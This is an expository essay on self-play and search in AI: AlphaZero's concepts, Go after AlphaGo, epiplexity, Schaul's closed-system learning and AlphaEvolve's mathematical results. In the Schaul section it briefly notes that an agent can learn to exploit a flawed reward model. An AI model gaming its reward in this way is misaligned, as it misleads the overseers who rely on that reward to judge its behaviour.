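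A score like that measures the strength of the whole program rather than its corner play alone. Part of the gain came from a better network design. In a separate comparison, two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo points. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same learning method but started from human games and used hand-designed features.

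### AlphaZero's openings and its match with Stockfish

AlphaZero's first published chess match was against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer championship. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The conditions may have favoured AlphaZero. Both programs had one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. Stockfish also ran 64 threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. But Silver and colleagues report that Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero did not win by examining more positions.

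Few of AlphaZero's openings were new. Silver and colleagues took the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 on its own and played each frequently at some point in training. They also ran 100-game matches against Stockfish from each opening, and AlphaZero came out ahead. Its strength evidently didn't depend on departing from human opening theory, so whatever was new in its chess must lie mostly in how it played after the opening. Players who studied its games noticed, for example, that it often advanced the pawns near the edges of the board.

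### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

People who look for patterns in a program's games tend to find ones they already have names for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by looking for concepts in AlphaZero's network instead.

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. To score a position for a concept, they multiply each activation by a weight and add the results. The list of weights, $v$, is the concept vector.

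They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late. For each position they ran the tree search and compared the line that AlphaZero would play with a line that the search had rejected. If the chosen line was clearly better, there should be some feature that it had more of. They looked for the simplest vector that would capture it:

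$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t\le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, $z_t^{-}$ is those in the rejected line, and $T$ is the number of moves. $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. As written, an all-zero vector would also qualify, so a working version has to exclude it. If the network had only two activations, with values of 0.9 and 0.4 in the chosen line and 0.3 and 0.4 in the rejected one, the method would put all the weight on the first. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues used several rejected lines for each position, branching off at different moves, to reduce the chance of fitting noise.

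They tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled, learning each vector from 80% of the examples and checking it on the rest. In one late layer, the inequalities held for 99% of the new examples when the concept was the presence of a particular piece, 92% when it was a theme from a set of strategy puzzles, and 76% when it was a feature that Stockfish calculates. Shifting the activations towards a theme's vector could also make the network better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions when it chooses moves.

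### Testing whether a concept is useful and new

A vector found this way might fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues required that another network be able to learn the concept. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20% of the test positions. They trained it to match the full version's move probabilities on positions that were good examples of the concept, then tested it on examples it had not seen. Other students, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved less on the concept.

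To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games by top human players through the network. They counted the independent directions in the activations as a rough measure of how many concepts each set contained. In the layer they studied most, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The raw positions were almost equally varied (728 directions against 730), so the difference arose inside the network.

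They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, first from one set and then from the other. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error than the other set's, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The test compares how AlphaZero's network represents two samples of positions. It doesn't measure human thinking, so a concept that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use could pass as new. A smaller error for one sample also doesn't mean that the concept is absent from the other.

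In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero combines known moves into a new plan, as in the corner trap in noughts and crosses. It attacks a knight with its bishop, provokes a pawn move, and only then retreats the bishop to the square where a grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. Provoking a pawn move this way is an old idea, but here it creates a small weakness that, in one line, lets AlphaZero give up its queen for a knight and a bishop four moves later and have the better position. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

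### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues then gave the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous, and the puzzle counts below are calculated from the percentages and the study's design.

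| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. No comparison group studied unrelated positions, and Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so an easier second set could account for some of the gain. Some of it may also come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. On the other hand, players in the final test often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which lowered their scores.

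At the start, four of the best players in the world missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves, and they called some of its ideas new or unnatural. This is more direct evidence of novelty than the count of directions, although other players may have found the moves before.

### How professional Go changed after 2016

If the programs' strategies were both new and good, people who studied them should have started to play differently and better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for this in more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

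Shin and colleagues used KataGo to measure the quality of human moves. For every position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. A move's quality is 100% minus the difference, so if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the human's gives 52%, the human's move scores 97%. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game at which the sequence so far matched no earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. If that happens at move 10, the game scores 50.

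The quality of human Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs in 2017. The novelty of their moves jumped at the same time, although it should have kept falling because each year's games add to the sequences that no longer count as new.

After adjusting for the player and the move number, Shin and colleagues found that novel moves improved by about 1.11 percentage points and familiar moves by about 0.60. Before 2016, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse. Departing from recorded play was therefore no longer much of a mistake on average, but novel moves did not become better than familiar ones.

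Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorized the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when the researchers removed these, the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also rose at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games no longer matched any recorded game, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. To check the rise in novelty, they added 600,000 moves from KataGo's games against itself to the database, as if KataGo had played them before 2016. The rise hardly changed, even though copying one of those sequences no longer counted as novel.

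These checks rule out rote copying of whole openings but not memorizing joseki, because a player can repeat a corner sequence in a game that is new as a whole. A player may also have learned the program's second choice, which would not count as a match. All the ratings come from KataGo, so a professional who picked up one of its errors would seem to have improved. Since programs of this kind easily beat professionals, most of the improvement is probably real. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused it and whether greater novelty led to better moves.

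### Poker and Diplomacy

Libratus, a poker program that developed its strategy mostly by playing against itself, defeated top professionals in 2017. It sometimes bet about $10,000 when there was only $100 or $200 to win, which players call an overbet. Noam Brown, who led the project, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that good players had ignored such bets because weak players made them at random. So the move was already familiar, and the new part was when to use it and with which hands. After the match, overbets became much more popular in high-stakes games.

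Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between European powers, is a less clear case. A program called Diplodocus, playing a version without messages, often built up Germany's navy and left its border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this worked very well, partly because most French players saw no threat in a German fleet and did not attack. If so, the strategy's success depended on its opponents' habits, and it might not work against better players. Zijlstra suspects that playing the full opening would improve the average result, but still won't do it because it risks throwing away a good game.

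### How much of the play is new

None of these studies measures what share of a program's strategies is new, and the closest figures differ widely depending on what is counted. Nearly every game a program plays is new as a whole, but the same is true of people, since 99% of professional Go games depart from previously recorded games within 21 moves. AlphaZero's games contain about 5% more directions in its network than human games do, but the number of directions is at best a crude proxy for the number of concepts.

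For single moves, the closest thing to an estimate comes from the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues measured how often the network's first choice, without any search, matched the move a professional had played. The two versions of AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0% and 51.3% of the time. These figures don't show that half of the program's moves were new, because professionals often disagree with one another, and even the network trained on human games matched their moves only 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, was three to five percentage points lower.

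Self-play arguably mostly rediscovers what people already know. AlphaZero found the popular chess openings, AlphaGo Zero found the common joseki, and the concepts that Schut and colleagues describe as new have strong links to familiar ones such as space and rook activity. In their account, AlphaZero often differs from human players in its priorities, giving less weight to material and king safety and switching more readily from one side of the board to the other.

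The rediscoveries also count in favour of self-play, because they show that a program can work out from the rules alone what people took centuries to learn. The differences that remain can be large enough to win 100 games out of 100. Hassabis thinks AlphaGo did come up with new strategy, but that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go.

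## What a system can learn without new data

AlphaZero started from the rules of chess, which fit on a few pages, and used no human games. It ended with megabytes of network weights that encode openings, tactics and the values of pieces in different positions. This is puzzling because the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that processing data can't add information to it.

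### The data processing inequality

The theorem concerns mutual information, written $I(X;W)$, which is the average amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin, and Ben, who is standing far away, reports the result correctly 90% of the time. His report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If Carol passes on Ben's report and also makes a mistake 10% of the time, her version is right 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. Even a perfect messenger couldn't raise the figure above 0.53. In general, if someone produces $Y$ from $X$ without looking at $W$ again, then

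$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

The rules of chess are fixed and known, so they contain no uncertainty, and by this measure a calculation that starts from them produces no information. By another measure, Kolmogorov complexity, it produces almost none. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. AlphaZero's weights fill a large file, but a short program could output them by repeating the training with the same rules, the same learning method and the same starting number for its random-number generator.

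Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept both results but argue that the results don't account for what AlphaZero learned, because both assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in every position from the rules alone. For anyone else, having the AlphaZero program is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialized chips.

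### Structure that computation creates

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information for an observer whose computing time is limited. Imagine sending someone a set of data in two parts. The first part is a program $P$ that gives a probability to every possible set of data. The second part identifies the actual data, $X$, and takes $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits, so it is short if the program made $X$ likely. Only programs that finish within a time limit $T$ qualify. The best one has the smallest expected total length:

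$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible data. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure the observer can learn from it. The expected length of the second part, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to the observer.

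For a million tosses of a fair coin, the best program is a very short one that makes all sequences equally likely. The epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is a million bits. A file that repeats 01 has almost no epiplexity or entropy. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, but one with a realistic amount of time can't tell the string from coin tosses. On a standard assumption from cryptography, Finzi and colleagues prove that the string has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as it has digits. A fixed calculation has therefore added information for this observer, although the information is of no use.

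Cellular automata show that a calculation can also add structure. In a row of 64 cells, each cell contains a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

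Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps only shift the row by 48 places, and the models soon predicted it as well as possible. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, they kept improving slowly for as long as training continued. Epiplexity was high only for rule 54, though the three programs are almost identical and did the same amount of computing. (As a rough estimate of epiplexity, one can plot a model's prediction error during training and take the area between the curve and its final level.)

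In a second experiment with rule 54, one kind of model had to predict the last row directly, while another could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct model did better, probably because it had learned how the travelling patterns behave. Above a certain computing budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, most likely by applying the rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity fell. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time would have little use for structure, such as the value of a rook, because they could follow every line to the end.

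Rearranging old data can also change what a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Records with the position first were harder to predict, but models trained on them were considerably better at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure in data, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues prove, again on a cryptographic assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guaranteed amount is very small compared with what large networks appear to learn. Most of the support for their explanation comes from experiments.

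### Nim and the biased coin

Computation can show what a set of rules implies, but it can't answer a question that the rules leave open. In the game of Nim, everything a player needs to know follows from the rules. Two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins.

In Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, only one of the twelve possible first moves wins. A program can find it by working backwards through the 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions that can arise. A player who faces an empty table has lost. Any other position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position; otherwise it is lost. Of the 120 positions, 18 are lost for the player to move. One of these has heaps of 1, 4 and 5, so the winning first move is to take two objects from the heap of 3. A learner with a table of values, like Sutton and Barto's for noughts and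 crosses, could find all this by playing against itself.

There is also a pattern, which appears when the heap sizes are written in binary:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A position is lost for the player to move exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. Here the twos column has a single 1, and taking two objects from the heap of 3 removes it. Any move from an all-even position changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd. From any other position, a player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in all the odd columns. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal, and it makes every column even. The empty table is all even, so a player who keeps restoring even columns will take the last object.

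The rule works for heaps of any size. With ten heaps of up to 1,000 objects, a table would need about 10³⁰ rows, so a learner that can't store that many has to find this rule or something close to it. Self-play may fail to find it, but the failure would not be due to missing facts about the world.

The bias of a real coin is such a fact. Suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time, and a programmer who has never examined it writes a simulator that sets the chance of heads to 50%. A million simulated tosses will give about 500,000 heads, usually to within 1,000. A learner that studies them will become increasingly certain of the wrong answer. In terms of the inequality, $W$ is the coin's bias, $X$ is what the programmer knew about it and $Y$ is the record of simulated tosses. $I(X;W)$ is zero, so $I(Y;W)$ is zero too, and a faster computer won't help. But 10,000 tosses of the real coin would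 give about 5,200 heads, four standard errors above the 5,000 expected from a fair coin.

A more detailed simulator could calculate the bias from the coin's shape and weight distribution, but somebody would have to measure those first. Without any measurement, the learner can still work out how to bet for every possible bias, but it can't find out which bias this coin has. For example, it can work out that a gambler who gets even odds on a coin with a 52% chance of heads will make money fastest in the long run by betting 4% of their money on heads each time.

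### Schaul's closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability if three conditions hold.

A closed system contains a learning agent and everything it interacts with. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, but these measurements never reach the agent because the system is closed. The agent has to learn from a proxy for them inside the system, such as a reward function or a critic. For a chess program, the proxy can be exact because the rules define a win.

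Schaul's first condition is feedback, which must be informative enough to learn from and stay in line with what the observer wants. The second is coverage: the agent must keep producing experience in all the areas the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't ensure this, since a critic that would rank the best behaviour highest can't help if the agent never tries that behaviour. The third is scale, or enough memory and computing power.

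Schaul points out that reinforcement learning corrects mistakes in behaviour but not in the feedback it learns from. The noughts-and-crosses program whose programmer forgot the diagonals will lose games if it overvalues a corner, and so lower its estimate. But it will never learn that diagonals should count, because the faulty rules score every game it plays. Whoever sets up a closed system therefore has to get the feedback right in advance.

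Schaul uses the term Socratic learning for the case in which an agent reads and writes language, and its own output becomes part of its later input. He asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers who debate undisturbed for thousands of years. They could produce a great deal of mathematics, but they couldn't learn the bias of a coin that none of them had tossed.

Schaul's example is a closed system containing a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an agent that earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement on the list. The agent can also invent lemmas, smaller results that it can reuse later. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

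Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released that proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checker and its mathematical library, certified it the next day. But the proof didn't come from a closed system. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge worked with the language model Claude, which he credits with the crucial steps, and built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement. Experts also had to provide one part of the feedback for the certification, by checking that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

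A closed system could in principle have found the proof without any training, by trying all possible Lean proofs in order of length. The checker would give perfect feedback, and the list would include every possible proof. But each doubling of computing power would let the search handle proofs only one bit longer, so it would never reach 17 million lines. In mathematics, nearly all the difficulty is therefore scale, the condition that Schaul sets aside on the grounds that computing power keeps growing.

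### Many small language games

Outside mathematics, feedback is the harder condition to meet. Schaul argues that no method used to train language models in 2024 provided enough of it. Predicting the next word of a text has a definite right answer, but the task is only loosely related to what users want and offers no guidance beyond the existing text. People's preferences are by definition what the observer wants, but collecting them brings in outside data, so the system is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past preferences can work inside a closed system, but it is unreliable on unfamiliar text, and the agent can learn to exploit it.

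Schaul proposes replacing the single universal critic with many narrow language games, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In his version, a language game is a set of rules, written as code, for an exchange between one or more players, with a score for each player at the end. A negotiation, a debate or an attempt to get round a chatbot's safeguards could each be a game. It is much easier to write a reliable score for one such game than for good use of language in general. A "meta-critic" then chooses which games the agent should play.

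The meta-critic has an easier job than a critic that grades every answer. If the agent plays 1,000 games and gives 10,000 answers in each, the meta-critic judges 1,000 games instead of ten million answers. It can also wait until the agent has played a game for a while before checking whether the game helped. No single game has to match the observer's wishes perfectly, as long as the mixture helps overall.

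But the meta-critic still needs a standard for what counts as help, and in a closed system it can't get one from the observer. Schaul suggests that a set of test tasks could guide the choice of games if it resembles what the observer cares about. That might work well, but then the designer has put the missing information into the system before closing it. Schaul also considers letting the agent write its own games. He acknowledges that this larger game has no well-defined feedback, and leaves open whether a substitute, such as the agent's rate of learning, would keep the agent improving toward what the observer cares about.

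Schaul's main claim depends heavily on the word "aligned", as the coin example shows. If the desired capability is to state the bias of a particular coin, feedback that rewards the right answer has to contain that answer, so the system can master the capability only if somebody has already supplied it. In such cases the three conditions restate the problem. They are more informative when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a proof or a game of Nim, because a short program can then give feedback on answers that nobody knows yet.

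### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton propose opening the system to the outside world and letting agents learn mostly from their own experience. Rewards would be based on measured consequences, which can show that an agent's beliefs are wrong in a way that a critic inside a closed system can't.

TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* summarizes a proposal that divides recent AI into three periods. AlphaGo belongs to an era of simulation and GPT-3 to an era of human data. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems by interacting with a formal proof checker. AlphaProof is an odd first example because a proof checker, like practice at Nim, provides no facts about the physical world. A health assistant that learns from its users' measurements does get such facts, as someone does by tossing a coin to estimate its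 bias.

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent has to keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection to relying on simulators is sound for facts like the coin's bias, but it would be too strong as a claim about all synthetic data, since every game that AlphaZero learned from was synthetic.

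Even with real measurements, someone still has to choose a reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a two-level process in which a small amount of human guidance determines how the system selects and combines measured signals. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards or what should happen when two signals conflict. Users of an open system can at least complain, and its designers can then change the reward.

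Silver objects to human data mainly because it limits a system to what people already know. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, notes that human raters might well have given AlphaGo's move 37 a thumbs-down. On a DeepMind podcast in 2025, Silver said that going beyond human knowledge would require AI systems to "figure things out for themselves".

In January 2026 Silver became a director of a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated aim is a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, which Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) describes as a step towards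 reinforcement learning "superlearners". By September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any research results. Its aim is also ambiguous, because a system that learns only in simulators could discover a great deal of mathematics but would learn about chemistry only what its programmers had put in.

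### How much human text contains

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think language models can still go a long way. Silver has illustrated the opposite view with a hypothetical language model that learned only from the writings of people who believed the Earth is flat. Training it further on its own judgments would presumably not correct this error, however good it became at arguing.

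But those writings might also contain travellers' notes on which stars they saw in the south, sailors' reports of ships that vanished hull first, and records of the round shadow on the Moon during eclipses. A model would predict these observations better if it represented the Earth as a sphere, even while it correctly predicted that the philosophers would call the Earth flat. The data processing inequality limits the model to the information in the text, which can be much more than the writers understood. Predicting the philosophers' words still rewards the model for repeating their mistake, so getting it to state the right answer is a separate problem.

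Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that a model can learn more than was in the process that produced its data. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. To test the idea, they generated sequences of eight symbols, using a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They showed the models part of the table and hid the rest. The program that generated the sequences looked up the probabilities, but the models learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, and their predictions came close to the theoretical optimum.

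This kind of inference can take a lot of computing power. In another test, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton, and the computing power the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. A text may therefore contain enough information to settle a question even though no realistic model can extract it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also evidence that AI can get beyond human knowledge without discarding it. Claude learned from human writing, and Alpöge's approach began with a human proof, but the result was new to everyone. It doesn't show that text alone is enough, since Lean checked the argument. It also doesn't show that a system can do without experiments, because a mathematical proof needs no new measurements, and no text contains the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

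## Search over programs and proofs with language models

Self-play and tree search worked in chess and Go because the rules define the legal moves and determine the winner. There is no short list of moves for finding a faster algorithm or a proof, but a computer can often check a finished attempt. Since 2023, several systems have used a language model to propose attempts and a verifier to determine which succeeded. Most of these systems have no opponent, and their developers don't describe them as self-play.

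### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, a DeepMind system from 2023, worked on the cap set problem. The problem starts with the 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and the goal is to find the largest one. Checking a collection is easy, because for any two lists only one possible third would break the rule, and 512 lists form just 130,816 pairs. Finding a large cap set is much harder. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) estimate the size of the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰.

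In FunSearch, a language model writes a short function that gives each list a priority, and a fixed routine builds the collection by adding lists in order of priority, leaving out any that would break the rule. The first function gives every list the same priority. After that, each prompt shows the model two earlier functions, the worse one first, and the model writes a third. The evaluator runs the new function and scores it by the size of the resulting cap set. With around a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists, beating the previous record of 496.

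Novelty is easier to establish here than in chess or Go, where it takes a search through game records. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a result better than the best one known can't simply have come from the model's training data. Someone might have found the same result earlier without publishing it, but that seems unlikely for a well-known problem. The programs were also short enough to read. In a related problem, the researchers noticed that the best function treated certain groups of positions alike, and they used this symmetry to look for larger solutions.

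AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), the successor to FunSearch, changes whole files of code instead of a single function. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs for inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, first on small, easy tests and then on harder ones. It adds the program and its scores to the database and repeats the cycle.

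Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve divides its programs into "islands" that develop separately, because a database that kept only the highest scorers would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. It also keeps good programs of different kinds, which can mean different lengths or levels of complexity (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

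AlphaEvolve's progress accumulates in the database, and the language model improves on programs it could hardly have written from scratch. The cycle does not train the model, whereas AlphaZero's network learns from its search.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, at the cost of extra additions. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

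All such methods have the same form. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* writes it as

$$AB=\sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s.$$

$L_s(A)$ and $R_s(B)$ are weighted sums of the entries of $A$ and $B$, respectively. Their product is a single number, and the fixed matrix $P_s$ determines where in the answer it goes. The number of terms, $r$, is therefore the number of multiplications. With 48 terms, there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights to find. To verify a solution, a computer expands the sum and compares 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones.

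DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022), which is based on AlphaZero, treated the search as a single-player game. Each move subtracted one term from the target, and the aim was to reach zero in as few moves as possible. It found a method that uses 47 multiplications but works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Its language model searched for a better program, and that program searched for the method's weights. The starting point was a standard program that adjusts the weights in small steps until the method's result is close to the correct product. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications, $r$, that it reached and the share of starts that reached it. It rounded the weights to integers or half-integers, so the methods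 it accepted were exact. The successful program added random noise, a penalty that drew the weights towards integers and half-integers, and several other changes.

Novikov and colleagues report that these changes took 15 mutations. Suppose each had a 1% chance of turning up in a given attempt. A model that had to make all 15 at once would need about 10³⁰ attempts. If each change improves the score, so that the database can keep it, about 1,500 attempts are enough. Search is therefore much easier with a graded score than when a solution either works completely or not at all.

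The counts fell for 14 of the sizes that Novikov and colleagues tested, including the first four below, but not for 5×5 matrices:

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 times 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4 times 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 times 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 times 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 times 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

Hassabis calls the matrix result AlphaEvolve's own "Move 37 moment". It is better established than the original move 37, since anyone can check the 4,096 coefficients, but its novelty depends on what counts as the same kind of method. Novikov and colleagues mention older methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications, but these don't have the form of the sum and don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. A method that works on blocks can save multiplications at every level. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of the 48-multiplication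 method take about 255 million multiplications, 10% fewer than five levels of the 49-multiplication one.

A complex multiplication takes at least three ordinary ones, so the new method did not at first help with ordinary numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) soon gave a version that needs no complex numbers and still uses 48 multiplications. In August 2026 Epoch AI still listed 48 as the best known count and reaching 47 as an open problem.

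AlphaEvolve can find a better method, but showing that none exists requires a proof, because no evaluator can run every possible program. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that for large $n \times n$ matrices the number of steps can grow almost as slowly as $n^{9/4}$, and in November it published a paper arguing that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, explains that faster multiplication would allow many sorting networks to be compressed into one. According to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), such compression would contradict a known limit on how little work is needed to check lists for repeats. The Lean version of the proof covers only methods that don't use division. Kasanmascheff also reports a competing claim, by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun,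 that the exponent is 2. For 4×4 matrices, OpenAI's limit would guarantee only that at least 12 multiplications or divisions are necessary. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-step method repeatedly gives an exponent of about 2.79, so its record for 4×4 matrices was not a record for large ones.

### AlphaEvolve on other problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be the best possible. The improvements varied widely in size. The side of the smallest known hexagon that holds a certain number of smaller ones fell from 4.000 to 3.942, while a bound in a problem of Paul Erdős fell only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

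Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a larger test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report that it rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, though they acknowledge that experts using conventional methods could probably have made some of the improvements too. AlphaEvolve's advantage was its short setup time, which averaged only a few hours per problem. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

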